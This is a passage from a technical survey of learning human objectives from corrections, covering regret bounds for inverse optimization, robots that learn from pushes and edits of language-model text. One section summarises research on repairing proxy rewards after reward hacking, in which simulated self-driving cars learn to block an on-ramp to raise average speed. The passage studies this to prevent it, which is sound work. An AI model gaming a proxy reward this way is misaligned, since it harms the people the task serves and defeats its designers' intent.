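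### The wrong place for an estimate

In the shop, the learner that best fit all past choices did worst. Bärmann and colleagues show that its regret can grow in proportion to T. In a simplified version of their example, the human cares only about the second of two features, so θ* = (0, 1). Every menu contains the option (0, 1), which she takes, and the option (a, 0), which is worthless to her. The number a is 1 in the first round, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2.

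Each time she refuses (a, 0), the learner infers that θ₂ ≥ aθ₁. Suppose it then picks an estimate with θ₂ = aθ₁ for the latest a. This estimate is consistent with all her past choices, though it makes the last one a tie. But a is slightly larger on each new menu, so the learner recommends (a, 0) again and loses 1 in every round.

The estimate fails because it lies on the edge of the knowledge set, where the next observed choice can rule it out while ruling out little else. An estimate in the middle seems safer, but *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) shows that it matters which of several definitions of the middle is used.

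Without task rewards, only the direction of θ* affects the human's choices, so Besbes and colleagues give it length 1. They also assume that any two options are at most 1 apart. If the angle φ between c and θ* is less than 90°, the loss is at most sin φ. This is because c·δ ≤ 0, so the most harmful δ points along the component of θ* perpendicular to c, which has length sin φ. The learner therefore minimises the worst possible loss in the next round by using the *circumcentre*, the direction whose largest angle to any remaining candidate is as small as possible. For a single round, no rule has a better general guarantee.

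But over many rounds, this rule can also have regret proportional to T. In three dimensions, suppose the candidates form half of a round cone, split lengthwise, whose curved side is 45° from the axis. The circumcentre is the axis, which lies on the flat face. Let θ* be in the middle of the curved side. An adversary offers two options chosen so that the plane separating the candidates under which one option is better from those under which the other is better lies just inside the flat face. The learner chooses wrongly and incurs regret of about 0.71, but the human's choice rules out only a thin slice of candidates. The remaining candidates still form nearly half a cone, with the circumcentre on the new flat face. If the slices are thin enough, the adversary can repeat this in all T rounds.

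Besbes and colleagues solve the problem by enclosing the candidates in a cone with an elliptical cross-section and using the cone's axis as the estimate. The axis is well inside the cone, so an adversary who causes a large loss must also reveal useful information. After a cut, the learner encloses the remaining candidates in a new cone, much as the 2017 ellipsoid algorithm does with ellipsoids. The learner skips this step when its choice was nearly optimal, because the cone could otherwise become too thin.

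If the candidates initially fit into a cone narrower than a half-space, the regret is at most of order d²·log T. A learner that knows nothing about θ* has no such cone, so it starts in a subspace where the candidates fit into one and adds dimensions as the human's choices require them, which raises the bound to d⁴·log T. This was the first regret bound for the problem that grew only logarithmically with T. Besbes and colleagues published the final version in the journal *Operations Research* in 2025.

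### A game with cutting planes

Gollapudi and colleagues, who call the problem *contextual recommendation*, lowered the bound to d·log T. They first turned the problem into a game without menus. A point θ* is hidden in a ball of radius 1. In each round, the learner chooses a point p, and a truthful source, called an *oracle*, returns a unit vector v such that θ*·v ≥ p·v. This places θ* on one side of the plane through p perpendicular to v. The learner's loss in that round is the distance from θ* to this plane, (θ* − p)·v.

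A good strategy for the game is also a good way to make recommendations. The learner uses p as its estimate and recommends the best option under p. If the human chooses the same option, it ignores the round. Otherwise it divides δ by its length |δ| and uses the result as the oracle's answer v. Options have length at most 1, so |δ| is at most 2, and the shared inequality gives

loss ≤ (θ* − p)·δ = |δ| · (θ* − p)·v ≤ 2 · (θ* − p)·v.

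A learner whose penalty in the game is at most ρ therefore has regret of at most 2ρ. On the wedding morning, its penalty is 0.49 and its loss is 0.15.

Classical cutting-plane methods bound the number of cuts made before one passes close to θ*, but later cuts may be far from θ* again. In this game, every cut adds to the learner's regret.

The game would be easier if the learner knew the direction v in advance. In a related problem, *contextual search*, the learner is given v and only has to decide where along it to cut. An earlier algorithm achieves a total loss of order d·log d there, however many rounds are played. In contextual recommendation, v depends on the learner's guess p. On the wedding morning, the guess (0, 0) makes the car propose the school street, and the florist's choice of the lane gives δ = (−0.5, 0.5). With the guess (−0.5, 0.5), the car proposes the lane followed by the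 school street, and the same choice gives δ = (−0.25, 0). An adversary who knows how the learner works can design the menu so that any p leads to a direction that causes a high loss.

Gollapudi and colleagues call an oracle *strong* if it can choose the direction v after seeing the learner's point p, and *weak* if it must fix the direction beforehand and can then choose only the sign. Against a weak oracle, the learner can prepare a number of points proportional to d⁴, at least one of which suits the fixed direction, and pick one at random, which gives an expected regret of order d⁵·log²d. A strong oracle can answer each of these points with a different direction that another point would have suited better. The learner could instead recommend a list containing the best option for every prepared point. If only the best item on the list counts, the regret is of order d²·log d, but the proof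 uses two million points for ten preferences.

### Where log T comes from

When mistakes had a minimum size ε, every cut left a small cube around θ* intact. Each cut through the centroid removed at least 37% of the knowledge set's volume, so the cuts had to end before the volume fell below the cube's. Without that minimum, the adversary can place a cut arbitrarily close to θ*, and the volume can shrink forever. The knowledge set might become long and thin, with almost no volume, and a cut across it can still be far from θ*.

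Gollapudi and colleagues therefore measure the volume of a fattened knowledge set, which also includes every point within a distance r of the original set. This volume is always at least that of a ball of radius r. The learner uses the centroid of the fattened set as p. If the knowledge set extends at least 50dr in the direction v, the cut reduces the fattened volume by at least 10%. This guaranteed reduction is less than 37% because the learner has to fatten the remaining piece again, which adds back some volume along the cut.

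Comparing the initial volume with the volume of the small ball shows that there are at most 9.5·d·ln(1 + 1/r) such cuts. Each adds at most 2 to the regret. Every other round adds at most 50dr, for a total of at most 50drT over those rounds.

The volume argument says nothing about distances much smaller than r, so r has to depend on T. For a fixed r, the second total grows in proportion to T. With r = 1/T it is only 50d, but the number of expensive cuts rises to 9.5·d·ln(T + 1). After doubling everything for the step from the game to recommendations, we get

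regret ≤ 38·d·ln(T + 1) + 100·d.

The bound would be smaller if the human corrected the learner only when the loss exceeded 1/T, because the learner would then know which of its errors were negligible. The fattening would be unnecessary, and by the calculation in the previous section, a learner that uses the plain centroid would make at most 2.18·d·ln(4T) mistakes. Without task rewards, each mistake would add at most 2 to the regret, and the rounds without a correction would add at most 1 in total. For ten preferences and a thousand rounds, the regret would be at most 363, compared with 3,623 from the formula above, although the limits on rewards and options differ slightly between the two settings.

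### A bound that does not depend on T

To remove T from the regret bound, Gollapudi and colleagues consider r = ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on simultaneously. If every cut removed a fixed share of the fattened volume for an r proportional to the learner's regret in that round, the number of cuts for each r would be at most proportional to d·ln(2/r). The total regret from those cuts would be at most proportional to d·r·ln(2/r). The sum of these totals over all r is finite, because r halves each time while the logarithm grows slowly.

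But each r has its own centroid, and the learner doesn't know which r matters until it sees v, so it needs a single point that works for every r. By a theorem of Fritz John, every convex set contains an ellipsoid that covers the whole set when enlarged d times around its centre. A cut through this centre leaves half of the ellipsoid on each side. Enlarging the ellipsoid d times multiplies its volume by dᵈ, so each side has at least 1/(2dᵈ) of the set's volume, and the same bound holds after fattening the set by any r.

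With this centre as its estimate, the learner has finite regret over unlimited rounds. But the share that the proof guarantees each cut will remove is tiny, only one part in 200 billion for ten preferences. The resulting regret bound is of order d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾, which Gollapudi and colleagues write as exp(O(d log d)). They prove a bound of the same form for the plain centroid of the knowledge set. They knew of no example where either rule does nearly so badly, and in 2021 they left open whether the regret of these rules is only polynomial in d.

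### The bounds for ten preferences

The table shows the leading term of each bound for d = 10. It omits all constant factors, which are large in some cases.

| Learner | Leading term | T = 1,000 | T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | √T | 32 | 1,000 |
| Elliptical cones | d⁴·ln T | 69,078 | 138,155 |
| Centroid of the fattened set | d·ln T | 69 | 138 |
| Centre of the John ellipsoid | d²⁽ᵈ⁺¹⁾ | 10²² | 10²² |

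Gradient descent has the lowest value for a thousand rounds even without constants. With constants, its bound is 63 for a thousand rounds and 2,000 for a million, compared with 3,623 and 6,245 for the centroid. No learner can lose more than 2 per round here, so the centroid's bound is worthless at a thousand rounds. It becomes lower than gradient descent's only after about 13 million rounds. The published proof for the John ellipsoid includes values of r that cannot occur. Leaving them out reduces its bound to about 10¹⁵, constants included, which is still far more than any human could lose.

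A learner with a high bound may do well in practice. Besbes and colleagues report that their algorithms outperformed gradient descent and multiplicative weights in every simulated shopping problem they tried.

The centroid rule is also slow, because the learner has to store every cut. In *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2025) estimate that each round takes on the order of d⁵T³ steps or more, not counting the search for the best option. With ten preferences (d = 10) and a thousand rounds (T = 1,000), this is 10¹⁴ steps per round. With a million rounds it is 10²³, and a computer that performs a trillion steps per second would need over 3,000 years for each round. Gradient descent needs only about d steps per round, however large T is, apart from finding the best option and keeping the estimate within the permitted set.

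### Choices that are better but not best

All these bounds assume that the human picks the best available option, which is unlikely if the options include every route across a city. Gollapudi and colleagues also study a human who sees a short list of recommendations and picks something at least as good as the best item on it. The list needs at least two items, because the human could accept a single recommendation every time and reveal nothing about their objective.

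The learner fills the rest of the list with random options from the menu. If the menu has A options and the learner adds H − 1 of them, the best option is among those added with probability (H − 1)/A, and the regret bound grows by a factor of A/(H − 1). With two items on the list and a million routes on the menu, the factor is a million.

No learner can avoid a large regret in this setting. In Gollapudi and colleagues' example, the menu has one mediocre option, worth 0.2, and other options whose number grows exponentially with d. One of these is worth 0.8 and the rest at most 0.08. The human takes the mediocre option unless the best one is on the learner's list. Each time the list omits the best option, the learner loses at least 0.6 and finds out only that the best option wasn't among the few it listed. The expected regret grows exponentially with d, even if the length of the list is also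 allowed to grow exponentially.

Shivaswamy and Joachims' bound is consistent with this result because it includes a penalty for unhelpful feedback, equal to the slack divided by α. If the preference perceptron recommends the mediocre option and the human accepts it, the gain is zero but the loss is 0.6, so the round adds 0.6 to the bound.

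## 2017–2026: corrections tested on robots and language models

The theorems about corrections assume that the human gives the learner a complete option that is better than the learner's own. Someone standing next to a robot arm is more likely to push it. Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance, so they yield to it and return to the planned path when the person lets go. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) instead treat a push as evidence that the robot planned its path for the wrong reward.

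### From a push to new weights

The robot first guesses which path the human wanted by shifting the planned path in the direction of the push. It spreads this shift smoothly over the points before and after, keeping the start and end fixed. Each path has a vector of feature totals, such as how close the cup stays to the table and how upright it is. Let δ be the guessed path's vector minus the planned path's vector.

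Bajcsy and colleagues assume that people tend to want paths with a high reward, but also paths near the planned one, because pushing takes effort. If x is the vector of the guessed path, its probability is proportional to

exp(θ*·x − λ · squared distance from the plan).

To get the probability itself, the robot would have to divide this by a total over all possible paths. That takes too long, so it approximates the total using only paths close to the plan. The approximation is reasonable if pushing is so tiring that people never ask for large changes. It gives

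ln P ≈ θ*·δ − λ · squared distance from the plan.

The last term doesn't contain θ*, so it has no effect on the estimate. The robot starts with a guess c₀ and assumes that θ* is normally distributed around it with variance α. After n pushes, the most probable reward is the θ that maximises

θ·(δ₁ + … + δₙ) − |θ − c₀|² / (2α).

Setting the derivative to zero gives θ = c₀ + α(δ₁ + … + δₙ), so each push adds αδ to the guess. This is the preference perceptron's update with step size α. The robot applies it during a movement and immediately replans the rest.

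Bajcsy and colleagues don't prove a bound on regret or mistakes. The perceptron's bound could apply to their robot if each push counted as a round, with some slack for each push the robot misreads. But the bound also requires a planner that finds the best path under the current weights, and theirs searches only for a local optimum. They also didn't measure the slack, so the bound couldn't be calculated for their experiment.

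### Ten people and a cup

In that experiment, an arm carried a cup to a table and did one thing wrong. It tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. Ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, did each task twice with an arm that learned from pushes and twice with one that only yielded to them. The researchers chose the correct reward themselves and showed everyone the desired path beforehand, because they could not have measured the participants' own preferences.

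Participants used significantly less force with the learning arm and spent less of each 15-second movement pushing. The arm's paths were also closer to the desired path. Afterwards, participants rated both arms on scales from 1 to 7, where higher is better.

| Quality | Arm that only yields | Arm that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Understands what the person wants | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| Needs little correction | 1.25 | 5.10 |
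| Works with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Reacts predictably | 4.90 | 4.70 |

Every difference is significant except the one in the last row. One participant said the learning arm sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

This test was easy for the learner because each task had only one unknown weight, so it was always clear which preference a push expressed. The other arm couldn't learn at all, so the results support learning from pushes in general but provide little evidence about this particular update.

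*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the simple update with alternatives in simulation. One alternative adopts the guessed path as the new plan without learning any weights. It needed more corrections than the simple update to keep a cup away from a laptop, because each push changed only part of the path. Another keeps a probability for every candidate reward instead of a single guess. On a task small enough to make this possible, its normalised regret was 0.55, compared with 0.62 for the simple update.

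### One feature at a time

When several weights are unknown, a push is ambiguous. Suppose someone presses the cup down towards the table and accidentally tilts it. The total for closeness to the table rises by 0.3 and the total for uprightness falls by 0.1. With α = 1, the robot adds 0.3 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second, so it gives less weight to keeping the cup upright. In 2018 the same group proposed changing only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. The robot then adds 0.3 to the first weight and leaves the second unchanged.

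The rule assumes that people try to fix one thing at a time and that changing one weight mainly changes the matching feature of the best path.

If these assumptions fail, the rule can turn a good correction into a bad update. Suppose the human's true weights are 1 for closeness to the table and −0.5 for closeness to their own body. A push raises the table total by 0.2 and the body total by 0.3, so it improves the path by 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05. But the body total changed most, so the robot learns only that the human likes having the cup close to them, which they actually dislike.

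The perceptron's proof relies on every update raising θ*·w by the human's gain. In this example, the full update raises it by 0.05, but the one-feature update lowers it by 0.15. The regret bound therefore doesn't carry over to the one-feature rule, and Losey and colleagues don't prove another one.

In their simulations, the two rules worked equally well for a human who made perfect corrections. A second simulated human wanted the cup lower but also tended to pull it towards their own body. This human had to correct the robot in 5.24 time steps on average under the full update and in 3.56 under the one-feature rule.

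Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. In one task the arm held the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle.

- When both weights were wrong, the one-feature rule ended with weights significantly closer to the correct ones.
- When only the height was wrong, the one-feature rule was better at leaving the angle alone but worse at learning the height.
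- In both tasks, the one-feature rule changed weights in the wrong direction less often.

Participants didn't save significant effort, though. They pushed about as hard and as long with either rule, and the regret of the arm's actual movements was similar when averaged over both tasks. They did report less need to undo things the robot had wrongly learned, but they knew which rule was running, and this may have influenced both their answers and how they pushed.

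### Using only the direction of a correction

Under both rules, a harder push changes the weights more, but few people can judge how hard to push to express a preference. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (2020) presents a method that ignores the size of a correction and requires only that its direction improve the robot's motion. Half of all possible corrections meet this requirement, because if a small change in one direction improves the motion, the same change in the opposite direction makes it worse.

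Each such correction gives a cutting plane. The robot planned the best motion under its guess c, so to a first approximation a small change in any direction leaves the motion's value under c the same. Let D be the rate at which the features change in the direction the human chose, and let R stand for any part of the reward that the robot knows. Then (c + R)·D = 0, but (θ* + R)·D > 0, because the human's change is an improvement. As in the cuts of 2017, R cancels, which leaves

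(θ* − c)·D > 0.

The plane passes exactly through c. This derivation requires a smooth motion that the robot can vary in every direction. If the robot's plan is at a limit, such as its top speed, (c + R)·D may not be zero.

If the learner uses the centroid of the knowledge set as its guess, then by Grünbaum's theorem at most 0.63ⁿ of the set's volume remains after n corrections. If the set starts as a cube, shrinking it to the volume of a cube with sides a tenth as long takes at most 16 corrections with three unknown weights and at most 51 with ten.

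However, a small volume doesn't guarantee a good estimate. These corrections have no minimum size, so the knowledge set can become long and thin, as in contextual recommendation, and leave one combination of weights almost undetermined.

The method provably converges to the true objective if the corrections point the right way. In a user study with two games and a test with a real quadrotor, it succeeded more often than earlier methods, with fewer corrections and fewer wasted early trials. This suggests that real people can use such a method effectively, though the higher success rate doesn't establish that all their corrections pointed the right way.

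### Demonstrating only the hard part

A learner sometimes needs more help than a push but less than a full demonstration. For example, a car that drives well on open roads but can't park needs only a demonstration of parking. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues (2018) let the human divide a task at points that every good path passes through, such as the doorway between two rooms. After one full demonstration, the learner tries each leg. If it takes more than the minimum number of steps plus a fixed allowance, the human demonstrates that leg. This resembles Amin and colleagues' version for single trips, in which the human starts from the state where the learner went wrong.

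The learner looks for a reward under which its behaviour resembles the human's demonstrations and also differs from its own failed attempts.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three grid mazes, the largest with 32 × 32 squares, and on a parking task with about 5,000 states. The method usually needed fewer demonstrated steps than a learner that received a full demonstration after every failure, although that learner did slightly better at first in the largest maze. Randomly chosen dividing points worked in one of the two smaller mazes and failed in the other.

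The demonstrations in these tests came from a program that computed the shortest paths, not from people, though a person chose the dividing points. There is no proved limit on the number of demonstrations. A count of steps is also a crude substitute for human judgement, since it would detect a car that gets lost on the way but not one that drives past the school.

### Edits to a text

People regularly correct language models, often without thinking of it as feedback. If the florist asks for a message to a customer and edits the draft before sending it, her version is presumably better than the draft, though she might have written an even better one with more time. In 2024, Tucker and colleagues applied coactive learning to language models by treating such edits as implicit feedback.

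The perceptron's regret bound doesn't apply directly to language models. It requires a reward that is linear in a fixed list of features and a learner that always proposes the best option under its weights. A language model has no such list, and it doesn't search all possible messages for the best one.

Edits can also be as ambiguous as pushes. If the florist's edit shortens a message and removes an apology, she may dislike long messages, apologies, or both. When she sends a mediocre draft unchanged because rewriting it isn't worth the time, the missing correction adds to the slack in the bound.

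### Repairing a reward that a human has written

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a partly wrong reward function written by a human, called the *proxy*. In one test, the proxy rewards a fleet of self-driving cars for the average speed on a motorway, and the cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody else can join.

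The true reward is the proxy plus an unknown correction g. This is the same sum as Amin and colleagues' R + θ*, with the proxy as the task reward and g as the latent reward. But here g only has to work for one task, and the learner represents it with a neural network instead of d numbers.

In each round the learner finds a policy that does well under the reward as repaired so far. It shows the human what this policy does, next to the behaviour of a *reference policy*, for example one that imitates a few human drivers. The human only says which they prefer. Their answers are partly random, and the probability that they prefer the first behaviour is

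1 / (1 + e^(−gap)),

where the gap is the true reward of the first minus that of the second. With a gap of 1, they prefer the better behaviour 73% of the time.

When a person's answer contradicts the proxy, the learner can raise the reward of the option she prefers or lower the reward of the other. On the florist's wedding morning, the task reward alone gives the school street 0.30 and the lane 0.10, but she prefers the lane. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favour lowering the school street's reward, because written rewards more often go wrong by overrating something bad than by underrating something good. Where the proxy already ranks two behaviours correctly, their method keeps the correction g close to zero. Both preferences weaken over time, so enough evidence can override them.

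They prove that a version of the method has regret of order κ·d·√T, ignoring logarithms and some smaller terms, when the learner knows how its actions change the state. d is the number of features, and κ is 1 divided by the smallest slope of the probability curve. κ is about 150 if total rewards can lie between −5 and 5, and about 22,000 if they can lie between −10 and 10. Where the curve is nearly flat, the human almost always prefers the better behaviour, so their answers give little information about how much better it is.

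The theorem assumes that total reward is linear in known features and that people's answers follow the formula above. It also requires that, when the comparison with the reference policy reveals too little, the learner instead compares the two policies it is most uncertain about among those that could still be the best.

The tests don't satisfy these conditions. Their rewards aren't linear in known features. Finding the two most uncertain policies would also take too much computation, so the tested version has no fallback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues state that the regret bound doesn't cover this version. They instead offer a second theorem, that once the learner's policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference policy.

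This second theorem does not seem to fully cover their experiments, although they think it does. It assumes error-free answers based on how far each behaviour falls short of the best choices, whereas the simulated humans judged total reward and answered partly at random. The guarantee would also be weak if the reference policy were poor, and in one test that policy waters only some of the tomatoes it should.

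The tests used four simulators, for pandemic restrictions, insulin doses, motorway traffic and the tomatoes, with three runs of each method and no human participants. After two repairs, the method did better than all five alternatives in every simulator except traffic, where it matched the best of them. But the repaired insulin reward still had a flaw. When the learner kept optimising it for much longer, the simulated patients' results eventually got worse.

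### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A person who pushes a robot arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the edge of the table and lengthens its path. The person might have wanted any of these changes. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) suggests that the human correct the surroundings instead of the robot's movement. The robot repeats the same movement in virtual or augmented reality, and the human moves objects until the movement is acceptable.

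Every feature that describes only the robot's motion has the same total before and after the edit, so its component of δ is zero. If the human moves only the laptop, the cutting plane constrains only the weights of features that involve the laptop. Amin and Singh's learner moved the walls of a maze to find out what a human wanted. Here the human chooses the change, so the robot doesn't need to plan an experiment.

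Ngui and colleagues use the edits to learn a new feature rather than a weight. They build on an earlier method in which the human moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong, such as directly above the laptop, to one where it is weak, and a neural network learns a quantity that decreases along that path. One of their networks receives each object's position relative to the robot's gripper. Moving the laptop ten centimetres to the left therefore changes its relative position just as moving the gripper ten centimetres to the right would, but leaves the other objects' relative positions unchanged.

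That exception mattered in a scene with a harmless cup next to the laptop. When the human moved the arm, every network learned to avoid the area around both objects. When the human moved the laptop, the network with relative positions learned nearly the correct feature. Two networks that had to learn the relations between objects avoided too large an area, and the earlier method failed to connect the feature with the laptop.

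The researchers produced all the edits and arm movements themselves, and they prove no guarantees. They leave a user study to future work, so it isn't known whether people would find it natural to move a laptop to teach a robot. They also suggest using edits that make a movement only just acceptable to find out how much a preference is worth, much as Amin and Singh measured rewards by searching for a point of indifference.

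### What happened before the correction

Most of these methods discard what the robot did before the human stepped in, but Wang and Fitzgerald also learn from it. They reason that people watch a robot continuously and step in when its behaviour has become bad enough. If so, the value of what the robot is doing should fall from one moment to the next until the interruption. In a second version, the value first rises to a peak and then falls. Either way, a single interruption provides many comparisons between neighbouring moments, as well as the comparison between the correction and the robot's original plan.

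The experiments used recorded corrections of a robot arm picking up and placing objects. In the first test, the learner had to infer the intended destination from a grid of about 2,500 points. The table gives the average error, measured as the distance between two probability distributions. Zero means a perfect match with the target.

| Comparisons used for learning | Linear value function | Neural network |
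|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, as whole paths | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Correction against plan, moment by moment | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Falling value before the interruption | 2.10 | 0.16 |
| Rising, then falling value before the interruption | 2.57 | 0.24 |

The linear value functions did much worse in every row, as the linear table did with real patients in Belogolovsky and colleagues' study. The bounds on mistakes and regret for the cutting-plane learners and the perceptron all assume a linear reward. A better list of features might close the gap, but with the features used here, a learner that made this assumption would have estimated people's preferences poorly.

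In the second test, the learner predicted how soon the human would step in. Comparisons from before the interruption were the most useful. A learner that used them and assumed falling value was off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.12 to 1.18 seconds for learners that used only the corrections. A learner that combined both kinds of comparison was among the best in both tests, and it did about as well on people whose corrections it was not trained on.

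Wang and Fitzgerald don't prove any guarantee, and their first test is easier than it sounds because the learner was given the true destinations during training. The assumption about timing can also mislead the learner, because if someone looks away and notices a problem late, the robot's behaviour may already be improving again when they step in. The researchers haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so it's unknown whether those values would reduce the number of corrections.

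## January 2025–August 2026: regret that stops growing with time

By 2021, a learner that watches a human's choices could achieve either regret of order d·log T or regret below a limit that is independent of T but exponential in d. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, call it an important open problem whether a limit can be both independent of T and polynomial in d. A bound that grows with T, however slowly, allows infinitely many mistakes. For example, a learner that loses 0.5 in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on has regret of order log T but never stops making mistakes.

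### The online Newton step

The first advance reduced the computation, but the regret bound still grew logarithmically with T. In January 2025, Sakaue and colleagues' *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* used the *online Newton step*, a general-purpose method from 2007, to achieve regret of order d·log T. The learner's work per round doesn't depend on T, whereas the centroid learner's does.

Gradient descent adds δ, the human's option minus the learner's, to the estimate c after multiplying it by a fixed step size. The online Newton step instead multiplies δ by the inverse of a d × d matrix A that records all the corrections so far:

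A = λI + (the sum of δδᵀ over all rounds up to now), new c = c + B·A⁻¹δ.

Here λ is a positive constant, I is the identity matrix and B is an upper bound on (θ* − c)·δ. If the new estimate is outside the set of rewards the learner considers possible, the learner replaces it with the nearest reward in that set, using A to measure distance.

Suppose λ = 1 and the florist's correction (−0.5, 0.5) arrives ten times. The tenth time, A⁻¹ shortens it to a sixth of its length. It would shorten a first correction in the perpendicular direction, (0.5, 0.5), only to two thirds. In a direction that has come up n times, the steps shrink roughly like 1/n. The logarithm comes from adding these steps, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n is about ln n.

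For the proof, let z = (θ* − c)·δ, which is the sum of the suboptimality loss and the loss. It lies between 0 and B. The proof tracks the squared distance (θ* − c)ᵀA(θ* − c), which changes twice in each round:

- Adding δδᵀ to A raises it by z², which is at most Bz.
- Moving c changes it by −2Bz + B²·δᵀA⁻¹δ. Returning to the set of possible rewards can only lower it further.

Each round therefore lowers the squared distance by at least Bz − B²·δᵀA⁻¹δ. If c starts at zero, the squared distance starts at λ|θ*|², and it can never become negative. So

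total of z ≤ λ|θ*|²/B + B · (total of δᵀA⁻¹δ).

Each term δᵀA⁻¹δ is at most the increase in the logarithm of A's determinant in that round. If no δ is longer than 2, these increases add up to at most d·ln(1 + 4T/(λd)). For rewards and options of length at most 1, we can take B = 4 and λ = 16d, which gives

regret ≤ 4d · (1 + ln(1 + T/(4d²))).

This version uses a simpler step size than the paper. Sakaue and colleagues derive a bound of the same order from a general theorem about the method. For ten preferences, this version limits regret to 90 over a thousand rounds and 353 over a million, compared with 3,623 and 6,245 for the centroid. Its bound falls below gradient descent's bound of 2√T after about 5,400 rounds, while the centroid's takes 13 million. Apart from finding the best option, each round takes on the order of d³ steps if the possible rewards form a ball, or about a thousand for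 ten preferences.

The proof above requires the human to choose optimally, because otherwise z can be negative and z² ≤ Bz fails.

### What any learner must lose

The same paper contains a lower bound. In each round t from 1 to d, the menu has only two options: the vector with 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere, and its negative. A coin toss sets each component of θ* to 1 or −1.

The human's earlier choices depended on other components, so they give the learner no information about component t. Any recommendation is therefore wrong with probability ½, and a wrong one incurs a loss of 2. The expected loss is 1 per round, or d over the first d rounds. Because this is an average over all the coin tosses, the expected loss must be at least d for at least one θ*, even if the learner randomizes. Later rounds cannot reduce the regret.

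This θ* has length √d. Many papers require θ* to have length at most 1, so each component has to be 1/√d or −1/√d. This divides every loss by √d, so the lower bound falls from d to √d, or from 10 to about 3.2 for ten preferences. The learner still faces the same menus and makes the same errors, because only the unit of reward has changed.

Sakaue and colleagues state the lower bound as Bd/4, which avoids choosing a unit. B is the largest possible dot product of a difference between two rewards and a difference between two options. It is 4 in the first version and 4/√d in the second. Their upper bound is proportional to B·d·log T, so in terms of B the two bounds differ only by a logarithmic factor. But a learner that knows only that all lengths are at most 1 has to allow for B = 4. Its upper bound is then of order d·log T, while the lower bound is √d, which leaves a gap of order √d·log T.

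With the same menus, Shivaswamy and Joachims' adversary forced a regret of 2√d. The coin tosses force only half as much, √d, but this bound also holds for learners that randomise.

Sakaue and colleagues point out that finite regret was already achievable for menus with two options, provided that the learner sees the menu first. With only two options, the direction of δ is fixed before the learner makes its estimate, as with Gollapudi and colleagues' weak oracle, so the earlier algorithm for that oracle gives regret of order d⁵·log²d.

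### Finite regret when there are no close calls

Regret also stays finite on larger menus if the best option is always clearly better than the others. In *Revisiting Online Learning Approach to Inverse Linear Optimization*, Sakaue and colleagues assume that every other option is worse than the best one by at least Δ times the distance between their vectors (loss ≥ Δ·|δ|).

Novikoff's argument shows why this helps. Let L be the preference perceptron's total loss, and suppose θ* and all the options have length at most 1.

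- Each update raises θ*·w by the loss in that round, so L = θ*·w, which is at most the length of w.
- The squared length of w is at most the total of |δ|².
- Because |δ| is at most 2, |δ|² ≤ 2|δ| ≤ 2 · loss/Δ. The total of |δ|² is therefore at most 2L/Δ.

Together these give L² ≤ 2L/Δ, so L ≤ 2/Δ, regardless of the dimension or the number of rounds. The paper doesn't state this bound; its theorem gives one of order 1/Δ² for a general form of gradient descent, which also covers the suboptimality loss. Neither learner needs to know Δ.

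On the florist's quiet days, the main road is worth 0 to her. Taking the lane first loses 0.05 at a distance of 0.5, a ratio of 0.1. The other two routes have higher ratios, so Δ = 0.1. If all her menus were like this one, the car's total loss could not exceed 20. But one morning with two almost equally good routes can make Δ tiny, and an adversary with unlimited rounds can keep offering routes that are even closer in value.

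Some problems always have a gap. If the components of θ* and of every option are whole numbers, two options are either equally good or differ in value by at least 1. If the best option is also always unique, Δ is at least 1 divided by the largest distance between two options.

### Bouquets and other M-convex menus

Oki and Sakaue replaced the assumption about values with one about the shape of the menu. Suppose the florist makes bouquets of twelve stems from the kinds of flower in stock, with at most five stems of any kind. Each bouquet is a vector of whole numbers, one for each kind. If one permitted bouquet has more roses than another, it must have fewer of some other kind, say tulips. Replacing a rose with a tulip in the first bouquet and a tulip with a rose in the second gives two permitted bouquets. A menu of whole-number vectors is *M-convex* if every surplus allows such an exchange.

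Not every menu has this property. If two routes across town each use two streets and have none in common, swapping a street from one for a street from the other breaks both routes.

On an M-convex menu, an option is best if and only if no single exchange improves it. To recommend the best bouquet, the learner therefore only needs to know how the florist ranks the flowers, not how much she values each one. When the florist uses a rose where she could have used a tulip, the learner finds out that she values roses at least as highly as tulips.

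A simple learner records these comparisons and follows any ranking that agrees with them. A mistake is a round in which the learner's choice differs from the human's. If no two kinds of flower have the same value, each mistake reveals at least one pair that the learner had in the wrong order. There are d(d − 1)/2 pairs among d kinds of flower, so the learner makes at most that many mistakes, or 45 for ten kinds.

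The learner can lower this limit by using the centroid of the values that remain possible. All the ways to give each of the d kinds of flower a value between 0 and 1 form a cube, which splits into d! pieces of equal volume, one for each ranking. Grünbaum's theorem implies that each mistake removes at least 1/e of the remaining volume. The piece with the florist's own ranking is never removed, so the learner makes at most 2.18·ln(d!) mistakes, or 32 for ten kinds. For a hundred kinds, the limit is 793 instead of 4,950.

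If the loss in a single round is bounded, the regret stays of order d·log d no matter how many rounds there are. Oki and Sakaue also adapted the coin-toss argument to M-convex menus, showing that regret of order d is unavoidable there. Their upper bound requires a finite number of rankings. On an arbitrary menu, even a tiny change in θ* can change the best option.

### Voting without hearing the result

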